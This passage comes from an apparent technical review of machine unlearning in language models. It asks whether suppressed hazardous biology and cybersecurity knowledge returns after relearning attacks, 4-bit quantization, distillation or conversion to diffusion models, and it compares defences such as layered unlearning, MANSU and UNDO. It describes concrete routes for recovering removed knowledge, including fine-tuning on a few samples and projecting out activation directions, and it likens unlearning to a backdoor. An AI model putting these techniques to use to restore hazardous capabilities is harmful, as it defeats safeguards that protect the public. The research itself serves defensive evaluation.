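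| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

Adaptive RMU adjusts how far RMU pushes activations according to their original size. NPO and SimNPO are more controlled forms of gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal such as "I don't know" to the answer it is meant to forget.

The model unlearned with RMU regained 27.4 points, averaged over the two subjects, or 99% of what unlearning had removed. Zephyr-7B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, also unlearned with RMU, regained 27.8 and 18.1 points, again 99% of the loss in each case. The number of points regained is a poor measure of a method's fragility because it depends on how many points the method removed. Llama 3.1 8B regained only 5.9 points after unlearning with DPO, but DPO had removed only 5.3. For each of the five methods that suppressed the knowledge without wrecking the model, relearning restored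 at least 95% of the loss.

After fine-tuning on 50 documents, the RMU model answered about 830 more WMDP questions correctly, or more than 16 per document. A full relearning test can't normally separate recovered knowledge from new learning, but this fine-tuning set was too small for new learning to explain much of the gain. The biology forget set alone contains over 24,000 papers, so 50 documents are unlikely to have stated more than a few of the answers. Ataee and Triantafillou did not run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never known the material, and they used only one strength of attack.

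The fine-tuning also restored knowledge that RMU was not supposed to touch. On small samples of MMLU questions, RMU had lowered Llama's score on virology and college biology from 77.5% to 60.0%, and on computer security from 75% to 50%. Both scores returned to their original values. The main measure in TRIAGE, an evaluation framework that looks inside unlearned models, also suggests that RMU affects neighbouring subjects. For a collection of texts $C$ and each weight $\theta_i$, it computes

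$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,$$

which is large when a small change in that weight would strongly affect the loss on those texts. The relative difference between these values before and after unlearning shows how much the method changed the model's processing of $C$. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, it was 7.05% on forget-set text, 6.04% on text from neighbouring subjects and 0.24% on WikiText.

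A large value does not mean that the method removed the knowledge. Among the eight methods that left Llama working, larger values went with more points regained in the relearning test (a correlation of 0.76). That correlation depends on three methods that had hardly changed the model and so left it nothing to regain. Among the other five, the correlation is slightly negative.

### Repairing a broken model

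Gradient ascent looks highly resistant in the table because it destroyed the model, which scored near chance on every subject before and after fine-tuning. Gradient ascent also reduced Zephyr-7B to chance, but fine-tuning on the same 50 documents raised that model's average score on the hazardous subjects from 24.5% to 41.0%. Its general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, not far below the original 60.4%.

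Most of what fine-tuning restored was therefore general ability. A model that can't process questions will fail at both virology and history, and fine-tuning that repairs this raises both scores. After fine-tuning, Zephyr had regained 83% of the general performance it had lost, but only 55% of what it had lost on the hazardous subjects. Gradient ascent may have done lasting damage to the hazardous knowledge, or that knowledge may have needed more fine-tuning to return. The 16.5 points are not evidence either way about how well gradient ascent removes a chosen subject.

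The same caution applies, more weakly, to RMU on Zephyr, where unlearning had lowered general accuracy from 60.4% to 51.9%. Some of the 27.8 points could come from repairing that general damage, but a loss of 8.5 points can't account for most of them. The result for RMU on Llama 3.1 8B is easier to interpret because general accuracy barely changed during unlearning or fine-tuning.

A model may also show little or no recovery because unlearning never lowered its score. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, RMU left the biology score at 83.0%, slightly above the original 81.5%, and fine-tuning barely changed it. Relearning results are informative only when unlearning has lowered the score on the chosen subject and the model still works on other subjects.

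### Biology knowledge restored by cybersecurity text

The clearest held-out result comes from Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*. They used a relative of RMU that adds a fixed vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. In the notation used earlier for RMU, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{F}\left\|h_\theta-(h_{\text{orig}}+c\,\mathbf{v})\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left\|h_\theta-h_{\text{orig}}\right\|^2,$$

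where $\mathbf{v}$ can be a random direction or one that stands for a concept such as truthfulness. The team made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, then fine-tuned it on five samples from the forget set of one subject and tested it on both. These are the results for a random direction:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 43.3% | 58.4% |
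| After unlearning | 26.8% | 25.3% | 55.9% |
| Fine-tuned on five biology samples | 59.0% | 33.6% | 57.5% |
| Fine-tuned on five cybersecurity samples | 58.1% | 42.3% | 58.2% |

Five samples of cybersecurity text restored 84% of the lost biology score, almost as much as five biology samples did. The cybersecurity samples contained at most about 5,000 tokens in all and could not have taught the model virology. A general recovery of the model's abilities can't explain the result either, since MMLU rose by only 2.3 points. The reverse effect was weaker, with five biology samples restoring 46% of the lost cybersecurity score.

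One plausible explanation is that unlearning had suppressed both subjects through a single mechanism, so training that undid the suppression for one subject also restored the other. Qian and colleagues similarly suggest that unlearning adds a shared "inhibitor", and that fine-tuning on part of the forgotten data switches off the inhibitor for all of that data. Dang and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Words from the forget set become triggers that push the activations towards a meaningless target, and even one such word in an otherwise harmless question can disrupt the answer. These accounts are all consistent with the wrapper account of fine-tuning.

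*Beyond forgetting* also tested for stored knowledge without any training. The team compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the direction in which they differed, and removed that direction from the unlearned model. The unlearned model's biology score rose to 62.8%. This method requires access to the original model, so it poses little threat when that model is secret, but the result is strong evidence that almost all the knowledge was still in the weights.

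### Harmless fine-tuning

Conversion trains a model on a general corpus, so it most resembles fine-tuning on harmless data. The evidence conflicts on whether such fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge. Besides the studies by Łucki and colleagues and by Doshi and Stickland, Ataee and Triantafillou cite a 2026 paper by Siddiqui and colleagues in which fine-tuning on the retain set alone brought forgotten knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on WikiText rapidly undid circuit breaking. But when Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on up to 1,000 samples of WikiText, the hazardous knowledge did not return.

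The choice of retain set may explain the negative result. Dang and colleagues had also used WikiText, though a different portion of it, as the retain set, so unlearning had trained the model to process such text exactly as before. Fine-tuning changes weights to lower the loss, and the suppression added hardly anything to the loss on WikiText, so undoing it would have lowered the loss very little.

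Perplexity measurements from TRIAGE fit this explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU left perplexity on WikiText unchanged, but multiplied it by about 100 on text from neighbouring subjects and by about 10,000 on forget-set text. Training on either of the last two should therefore strongly counteract the suppression. Dang and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned on WMDP's retain sets, where a small number of samples was enough for full recovery. The biology retain set consists of general papers, from which the benchmark's developers had excluded the forget-set papers and, by keyword, the topics of the test questions.

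Filtering the conversion corpus may therefore fail to protect an unlearned model. Removing every document on dangerous virology would still leave ordinary biology, which was enough to restore the unlearned knowledge in these experiments. A model whose original training data was filtered would be less vulnerable.

### Layered unlearning

If fine-tuning releases everything because a single inhibitor suppresses everything, then several separate inhibitors should limit the damage. Qian and colleagues tried to create them by unlearning in stages. They divided the forget set into folds $F_1,\dots,F_k$ and, at stage $i$, applied an ordinary unlearning method $U$ as follows:

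$$\theta_i=U\left(\theta_{i-1};\ \text{forget } F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i;\ \text{retain } R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\right).$$

With three folds, A, B and C, the model first forgets A while keeping B and C, then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally forgets all three. The first stage requires an inhibitor that suppresses A but not B or C. Later fine-tuning on C may switch off whatever suppresses C, but it should leave the inhibitor specific to A in place.

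Layered unlearning worked as intended in a small classification problem with two folds, A and B. Retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning did not protect B from retraining on A, which restored accuracy on B to 96%.

The team then applied the method to Zephyr-7B and WMDP, using RMU for unlearning. They fine-tuned the model on one fold, using either multiple-choice questions or raw text on the same material, and tested it on another. The table gives the best accuracy on the held-out fold, where guessing would score 25%.

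| Fine-tuned on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C → B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A → B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B → C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

The 26% is impressive, since fine-tuning on the last fold restored almost none of the knowledge in the first. But anyone with material from the first fold can recover the last one more easily than with ordinary RMU. The developer would have to put the most dangerous knowledge in the first fold and hope that attackers have only material from later ones.

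Raw text, which conversion uses, weakens the protection further. Averaged over all six rows, questions restored the held-out fold to 42.5% with ordinary RMU and 38.5% with the layered version. With raw text, the averages are 47.3% and 46.5%, so the layered version has almost no advantage overall. Qian and colleagues split the questions at random, so some of the recovery may reflect overlap between folds. In their classification problem, folds that overlapped less were harder to recover from each other.

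In a second toy experiment, the team trained a one-layer transformer on sequences made of three tokens, made it unlearn two behaviors, and retrained it on one of them. Accuracy on the other rose to about 75% after ordinary unlearning and 51% after layered unlearning. Copying the layered model's attention weights into the ordinarily unlearned model lowered that model's accuracy to 52%, while copying the weights that encode the tokens had little effect. The protection in this model was therefore in the attention weights, and conversion to a diffusion model changes how attention works. A one-layer model with three tokens is very different from a language model, but the result is a reason to doubt that layered protection would survive conversion.

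### Other claims of resistance

Qian and colleagues note that several earlier defences, including circuit breaking and training against simulated tampering, had not consistently withstood relearning in a 2024 comparison by Che and colleagues. The strongest test that their own layered method arguably passed was C → A with raw text, where it held accuracy to 36% instead of 50%. They did not test harmless fine-tuning. They conjecture that layering would make related text hardly more useful to an attacker than unrelated text.

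In their 2026 paper, Siddiqui and colleagues also proposed a tamper-resistant method that regularizes the change in the weights. The TRIAGE experiments tested neither this method nor layered unlearning, so the results don't show how either would compare with RMU under the same attack.

A few models in *Beyond forgetting* initially appear to resist relearning, although Dang and colleagues did not design them to. When the added vector represented positive sentiment instead of a random direction, fine-tuning on five biology samples raised the biology score only from 26.5% to 29.1%, while MMLU rose slightly. Removing the direction that separated the model from the original brought the biology score back to 63.8%, so a developer who ran only the relearning test might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. When the vector represented truthfulness, the five samples restored none of the biology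 score, but MMLU fell from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the fine-tuning had probably damaged the model. Changing the target vector evidently made the knowledge harder to recover by fine-tuning but did not remove it.

### Conversion as further training

Conversion uses far more text than any of these tests. In the WikiText experiment, Dang and colleagues trained their models on at most about 3 million tokens, counting repeats. Converting Qwen2.5 into Dream took 0.6 trillion tokens, roughly 200,000 times as many. Even if harmless text restores knowledge very slowly, a conversion that long might use enough of it to do so. A general corpus would also include the ordinary biology text that brought the knowledge back quickly.

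Changing the training objective could speed up the recovery of unlearned knowledge. An autoregressive model that has just switched to filling in masks predicts almost all text badly, including encyclopedia articles that unlearning did not affect. Training on the new objective therefore changes weights throughout the network from the start, whereas fine-tuning on WikiText required little change. Much of this change will be unrelated to the suppression, but unlearning may have relied on small weight adjustments that it would erase.

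Long training could also have the opposite effect and make the stored knowledge fade. Every successful recovery described here took little fine-tuning, which left almost no time for fading, but conversion would allow far more. If the knowledge becomes accessible early in conversion and fades later, a test at the end could find no knowledge even though an intermediate version of the model had it.

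None of these experiments changed the attention pattern or the loss, so they don't show which effect would be stronger. The evidence for recovery also comes only from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, because most of the methods barely affected Qwen3-32B in the first place. At that smaller size, though, a model unlearned with RMU or a closely related method still has nearly all the hazardous knowledge in its weights when conversion begins.

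## Quantizing and distilling unlearned models

Developers routinely quantize and distil models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge even without fine-tuning, while distilling an unlearned model into a randomly initialized one can make the removal last.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

A simple quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step $D$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write this for $N$ bits per weight as

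$$Q(w)=D\cdot\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{D}\right),\qquad D=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

For weights between −1 and 1, the step is 1/8 (0.125) at 4 bits and 1/128 (about 0.0078) at 8 bits. Weights that round to the same multiple of the step form a bucket of width $D$.

Suppose unlearning raises one weight from 0.300 to 0.301. At 4 bits both values round to 0.25, so the quantized model contains no trace of the change. A weight that rose from 0.312 to 0.313 would cross the edge of its bucket, at 0.3125, and round to 0.375 instead of 0.25. When the change $d$ is smaller than $D$, only weights within $d$ of the edge ahead of them can cross it. If weights fall evenly across their buckets, the share that cross is

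$$P(\text{new bucket})=\frac{d}{D}.$$

A change of 0.001 therefore moves 0.8% of weights to another bucket at 4 bits and 12.8% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the other 99.2% get the same values they would have had if the developer had quantized the original model.

The formula doesn't prove that the knowledge will return, because rounding preserves the average change across many weights. The 0.8% of weights that cross an edge each jump by a whole step of 0.125, which averages out to the same 0.001 change as before rounding. Quantization replaces many small, precise changes with a few large, haphazard ones, and only an experiment can show whether these still suppress the answer.

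Unlearning changes weights very little because developers want to protect everything else the model knows. Zhang and colleagues note that common benchmarks use learning rates (which set the size of each update) of 0.00001 or less for unlearning, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured the weight changes in a Llama 2 7B model unlearned by gradient difference. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. When the original and unlearned models were quantized with a separate step size for each weight matrix, 99.94% of their weights matched at 4 bits and 99.0% at 8 bits.

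Practical quantizers often use finer steps than these, because they set the step for smaller groups of weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports a smallest 4-bit step of about 0.00084 in part of Llama 3.1 8B. At that step size, an average change of 0.00003 would still move only about 3.5% of weights to a new bucket.

### Removed text that returns at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on MUSE, a benchmark in which developers try to remove BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels from a model fine-tuned on them. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's output overlaps with the true text. The table gives their results for unlearning the news articles by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

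| Model | Reciting removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4 bits | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, 8 bits | 15.3 | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Never trained on the removed articles, full precision | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
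| Never trained on the removed articles, 4 bits | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

When quantized to 4 bits, the unlearned model scores almost the same as the quantized original on all three measures. Quantizing the model that never trained on the removed articles raised its score on one measure by three points and lowered it on another by two, so quantization doesn't create knowledge of the articles. Quantization therefore undid the unlearning, but not the effect of keeping the articles out of the training data.

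The result also held for quantization methods less crude than simple rounding. GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to limit quantization error, gave recitation scores of 33.2 and 33.7.

Across both datasets and the four methods that protect permitted knowledge, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Individual results were higher than 83%, though later work sometimes quotes that average as a maximum. On the Harry Potter novels, the model unlearned with the method in the table kept 13% of the original's ability to recite the text, and quantization raised this to 89%.

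That 89% is relative to the quantized original, which could recite less than the full-precision version. Relative to that version, the figure would be 76%. The choice of baseline also explains why *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the news articles, a rise from 13% to 54%. Its underlying scores match those of Zhang and colleagues, and dividing by the quantized original's score would give 92% instead of 54%. In both cases, the higher figure is a better measure of how much unlearning the rounding reversed, and the lower figure is a better measure of how much text a user could extract.

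The scores hardly changed at 8 bits. The derivation predicts less recovery there, but it also predicts that most small changes will still disappear. Mishra and Mehreen found that 99% of weights returned to their original buckets at 8 bits, using the same benchmark and one of the same methods, but a coarser quantizer. A removal can evidently survive when only a small share of weights keep any trace of it, so the share of matching weights predicts recovery poorly.

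Wang and colleagues explain the recovery by the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights. If rounding changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(W+\Delta W)\approx\mathcal{L}(W)+g^{\top}\Delta W+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W^{\top}H\,\Delta W,$$

where $g$ is the slope and $H$ the curvature. They found that the forget loss curves much more sharply than the retain loss, so a small displacement in almost any direction could undo the forgetting while doing little harm to other abilities.

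Both explanations may be partly right, but the table better supports a return to the original weights. Quantization nearly doubled the unlearned model's score on retained articles, from 23.1 to 45.8. Rounding most weights back to their old values would repair the damage from unlearning, but random displacement normally would not.

### Defences against rounding

If small changes disappear, a developer can try making larger ones. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which unlearns with a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. On the Harry Potter novels, it held the quantized model's recitation score to 16.4 instead of 75.6. With NPO and the same retain-set penalty, SURE prevented recitation, but the quantized model still answered questions about the novels as well as the quantized original did. With gradient difference, SURE reduced the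 model's scores on general tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge to almost zero. Zhang and colleagues concede that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

Wang and colleagues instead simulate rounding during unlearning. They round the roughly 0.1% of weights to which the forget loss is most sensitive, so that the model has to forget in a way that tolerates rounding. They also freeze the layers that matter more to permitted knowledge. On the news articles, with the unlearning method in the table, the quantized model scored 22.2 for recitation and 33.0 on questions about removed articles, close to a model that had never seen them. SURE scored 19.3 and 34.6. The new method preserved more permitted knowledge than SURE, scoring 38.9 on retained articles compared with 32.5, but the quantized model that never trained on the removed articles scored 46.5.

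Mishra and Mehreen penalize the unlearned model when its raw output scores on forget-set text are too close to the original model's. They report that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results for the news articles show almost no protection. After quantization, the best version scored 24.2 for recitation and 47.4 on questions, against 24.4 and 49.5 for gradient difference without the penalty. This isn't surprising, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in output without moving most of the weights to a new quantization bucket.

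The most direct defence comes from Sadhu and colleagues, who begin with an estimate of how large the changes can be. Suppose unlearning changes $n$ weights by $\delta$ each, and each change raises the loss on permitted text by about $\tfrac{1}{2}F\delta^2$, where $F$ measures that loss's sensitivity to the weight. If the developer tolerates a total increase of $\epsilon$, then

$$|\delta|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{nF}}.$$

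With $\epsilon=0.02$, $F$ of about 1 and 8 billion weights, each change can be at most 0.0000022, about 380 times smaller than the smallest 4-bit step. To make each change as large as that step, the developer would have to limit unlearning to about 57,000 weights.

Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, picks out the layers that contribute most to answers about the forget set and skips the weights most important to permitted knowledge, which leaves about 3% of the model to edit. After unlearning, it enlarges every change in those layers to at least the size of the smallest quantization step. They say this guarantees that the changes survive quantization, but the steps in their 4-bit format vary in width, so a change as large as the smallest step can still disappear where the steps are wider.

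### Methods that left little to recover

MANSU and six existing methods gave these results on Llama 3.1 8B and WMDP's biology questions:

| Method | Biology, full precision | Biology, 4 bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.3% | Not reported | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent on three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
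| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| SimNPO with updates steered away from permitted knowledge | 23.0% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| LUNAR, which redirects activations | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Recovery is much weaker here than on MUSE. Quantization restored five of the 50 points that gradient ascent had removed, and the model's MMLU score shows that gradient ascent had ruined it anyway. The largest recovery in the main results was for Qwen3-8B on cybersecurity, where SimNPO had lowered the score from 53.7% to 27.0% and quantization raised it to 40.3%, reversing half the loss.

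Sadhu and colleagues argue that existing methods fail either because quantizing the model to 4 bits restores what it had forgotten, or because the unlearning survives quantization but barely changed the model. The second problem was common in a wider set of 94 experiments, which included smaller models. Methods such as NPO and SimNPO lowered scores on the forget set by an average of only 1.6 points, so quantization had almost nothing to restore. When the team applied SimNPO more forcefully, as in the table, the forgetting survived quantization but the model's general ability collapsed.

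NPO only partly fits this account. On Llama 3.1 8B, it removed 32 points of biology knowledge and lowered the MMLU score by four points, and quantizing to 4 bits restored none of that knowledge. This is nearly the same result as MANSU's. On Qwen3-8B, NPO removed 52 points and quantization restored 3.7. The return of unlearned knowledge after quantization is therefore a serious risk but not inevitable, and how much returns depends on the model and method.

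The case for MANSU's last step, the enlargement, is also weaker than it looks. When Sadhu and colleagues left it out, the biology score was 51.3% and still fell slightly at 4 bits. Confining the changes to fewer layers was apparently enough to prevent recovery in this test, and the enlargement mainly deepened the forgetting. Without it, the chemistry and cybersecurity scores recovered by less than half a point.

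Surviving quantization doesn't show that a method erased anything. Sadhu and colleagues measured how much each method changed the internal processing that originally produced the answers, with zero meaning no change. LUNAR scored 0.04, almost no change, yet quantization restored only 1.7 of the 14 points that LUNAR had removed. A developer who tested only with quantization would miss the remaining knowledge.

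The same team's results on MUSE seem to contradict the earlier ones. With gradient ascent or SimNPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on the removed Harry Potter text both before and after quantization. But it also scored zero on the benchmark's measure of permitted knowledge, despite an MMLU score above 50%. These methods had probably removed everything connected with the novels, which is much easier than removing part of a subject and keeping the rest.

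### One teacher and two students

Distillation gives a cleaner test of what old weights contribute. In the Korean experiment, where a bilingual model learned to imitate an English-only oracle, Lee and colleagues gave the same training to a second student, which had the same architecture but started from random weights. Both students minimized the difference between their predictions and the oracle's:

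$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})\right)\right].$$

The loss approached zero for both students. The team then fine-tuned them on about 8 million tokens of Korean. The student that had started from random weights learned the language about as slowly as the oracle, while the formerly bilingual student had a head start.

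The team found the same pattern in arithmetic. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four operations, and an oracle on addition and subtraction only. Two students, one starting from the first model's weights and the other from random weights, learned to imitate the oracle. When the team fine-tuned the models on multiplication and division, only the student that started from the first model's weights relearned much faster than the oracle. In both experiments, the team tried ten learning rates for each model and compared each model's fastest recovery, so the difference doesn't come from a learning rate that happened to favour one student.

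The two students in each experiment had the same architecture, teacher, text and loss, and differed only in their starting weights. Like gradient difference, the distillation loss depends only on outputs, so once the bilingual student's predictions match the oracle's, the loss doesn't push training to remove any knowledge of Korean left in the weights. The randomly initialized student starts with no knowledge of Korean, and although it processes Korean text during distillation, it learns to copy a teacher that can't predict that text.

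### Distilling an unlearned teacher

Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model, because a developer who had an oracle could simply release it. In their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, they first applied gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to a model that had the unwanted ability. They then trained a randomly initialized student of the same architecture to imitate the unlearned model on the original pretraining text, including its Korean portion.

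With all three methods, the students relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. For the language model, maximum entropy had raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would score by giving every token the same probability. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The teacher's outputs therefore contained almost no information about Korean but were still useful for teaching English.

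In arithmetic, RMU produced a worse teacher than maximum entropy did. RMU cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 62% and left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, whereas maximum entropy left 80% and 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU model was less durable than the other students but more durable than its teacher. If an unlearned model no longer answers that Hsiao's father was a civil engineer but still gives "civil" a higher probability than other professions, its student can learn the association.

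The order of the two steps matters for the same reason. If a developer distils the original model, the student can acquire hazardous knowledge even when hazardous documents are left out of the distillation text, because the teacher's predictions on permitted text can reveal it. For example, given a harmless sentence about a summer job that begins "her father worked as a", the teacher would assign a high probability to "civil", whatever the next word in the text actually was, and the student would learn to do the same.

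Unlearn-and-Distill needs far fewer labels than filtering. Unlearning used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation used unlabelled text, whereas a filter has to classify the whole corpus. The main drawback is the extra computation. The student trained for as many steps as the original model, so a developer who wasn't already planning to distil would have to run something close to a second pretraining.

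### Damaging the weights and repairing them

To reduce that cost, Lee and colleagues tried starting the student part of the way between the unlearned weights and random ones. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), sets the student's starting weights to

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0$, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, it starts from random weights. The team then distilled the damaged student until it recovered at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on permitted tasks, or until it had gone through the pretraining data once.

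Most of the experiments used $\beta=0.1$, so the damage came mainly from shrinking the weights. For example, with $\alpha=0.6$, a weight of 0.050 and a noise value of 0.020 would give a new weight of 0.0212, of which the noise contributes 0.0012. More damage made relearning slower but required more computation to repair. With $\alpha=0.6$, the repair took about 35% as much text as pretraining in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as perfect filtering and used 60–80% of the computation of training from scratch.

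In these small experiments, UNDO also resisted relearning better than three other methods, including two designed to make unlearning withstand later changes to the model. Those methods seemed to work well immediately after unlearning but lost much of their effect during 500 steps of relearning.

The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied maximum entropy or RMU to Gemma 2 2B, reduced all the weights by a quarter without adding noise, and distilled on 300 million tokens. These models relearned biology and cybersecurity more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, even under the most effective of several types of fine-tuning. But their MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%, and other durable methods had a similar tradeoff between general ability and resistance to relearning.

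More damage would probably have improved durability, but the team couldn't repair it. With $\alpha=0.35$, the repaired model scored 37% on MMLU, and with $\alpha=0.6$ it scored 25%, the level of random guessing. The team attributes the low scores to too little repair training, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount originally used to train Gemma. A large developer could run a longer repair, but these results don't show how well it would work on a model of commercial size.

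The language and arithmetic experiments also made the task unusually easy. Korean made up half of the first model's training text and is easy to tell apart from English, whereas hazardous virology is a tiny part of a corpus and overlaps with ordinary biology. The language models had 100 million parameters and were weak even at English, where a loss of 4.94 means they typically gave the correct token a probability of 0.7%. A more capable student might infer more from the information left in its teacher's outputs.

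### Old weights and new forms

Quantization changes a model's weights only slightly but can restore most of what unlearning removed, while distillation into a randomly initialized student replaces every weight and the removal lasts. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to the risk that removed knowledge will return. Whether the new model inherits the old weights seems to matter more. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because the two procedures differ in many other ways. The experiments with two students are much stronger evidence because the students differed only in their starting weights.

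The data-processing inequality implies that starting from random weights should protect students of any architecture. However, all the students in these experiments had their teacher's architecture, so the prediction for other architectures is only theoretical. It also doesn't apply to students that start with some of the teacher's weights, as they often do when developers distil transformers into state-space models.

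A converted model starts from old weights, so it is closer to the formerly bilingual student than to the random one. UNDO shows that recovery isn't inevitable even with inherited weights, because damaging the weights and then retraining enough can erase what unlearning had only suppressed. In the WMDP experiments, the damage itself can't have removed any information, since dividing every weight by 0.75 would restore the unlearned model exactly. Any durability the models gained must have come from the training that followed.

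Conversion also disrupts a model and then retrains it, but under conditions less favourable to removal. In the language experiment, UNDO with $\alpha=0.6$ needed about 35% as much text as pretraining, while the conversion of Qwen2.5 into Dream used about 3%. UNDO also trains the student on the outputs of a teacher that has already suppressed the subject. Conversion usually uses real text, so passages that touch on the removed subject train the model to predict the words that unlearning had suppressed.

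## Converting autoregressive models into diffusion and state-space models

No published study appears to have directly tested whether unlearning survives conversion, which would mean making an autoregressive model unlearn a subject, converting it, and measuring how much of the forgotten knowledge comes back. The closest experiments apply unlearning to models that are already diffusion models. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) does this with LLaDA and Dream. Dream's developers had already converted it from Qwen2.5 before the unlearning began. The rest of the evidence is indirect, because it comes mostly from conversions of models in which nobody had suppressed any knowledge.

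### Four steps to a diffusion model

To convert an autoregressive model, Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, copy all its weights into a second network of the same design, then switch the copy from causal to bidirectional attention. The switch changes no weights, but it changes what every layer receives. In "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a civil engineer", the position of "father" can now draw on "engineer", which it could not do during the original training.

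The third step shifts the outputs by one position. An autoregressive model's output at "a" in "her father worked as a" predicts the word after "a". If the conversion masks that word, the old network's prediction for it is still at "a", one position before the mask. The converted model therefore reads its prediction for position $i$ from position $i-1$, which lets it use the old output layer from the start. In the last step, the model trains on text with randomly masked tokens, as LLaDA does.

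Other recipes follow the same outline but differ in how they change causal attention to bidirectional. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unifusion*, made the change gradually while converting GPT-2 models, which they trained to correct randomly replaced tokens instead of filling in masked ones. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PreDiff-LM*, kept causal attention within the prompt and used bidirectional attention only for the text the model has to fill in. Their 364-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 28.7, compared with 34.1 for one with bidirectional attention everywhere. Their model got below 50 in about 8,000 training steps, while a smaller diffusion model trained from random weights needed about 350,000. These last two models weren't matched in size or training budget, but so wide a gap suggests that the converted model used much of what it had inherited.

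### LLaDA2.0 and the gradual route

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) made the largest conversions so far in *LLaDA2.0*, starting from two autoregressive models, Ling-mini-2.0 (16 billion parameters) and Ling-flash-2.0 (100 billion). They warn that switching objectives directly often makes training unstable and severely damages the knowledge from pretraining, so they changed the objective in stages.

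Their method divides a text into $K$ blocks. The model generates the blocks from left to right but fills in the tokens within each block by unmasking. With $H_k$ for the masked positions in block $k$, and the masking and weighting used earlier for LLaDA, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,H}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in H_k}\frac{-\log p_\theta\left(x^i\mid x_{<k},\,\tilde{x}_k\right)}{t}\right],$$

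where $x_{<k}$ is the undamaged text of the earlier blocks and $\tilde{x}_k$ is the damaged text of the current one. If each block holds a single token, the algorithm masks that token with probability $t$ and weights its loss by $1/t$. The two factors cancel, which leaves the ordinary next-token loss. An autoregressive model is therefore already a block diffusion model with a block size of 1.

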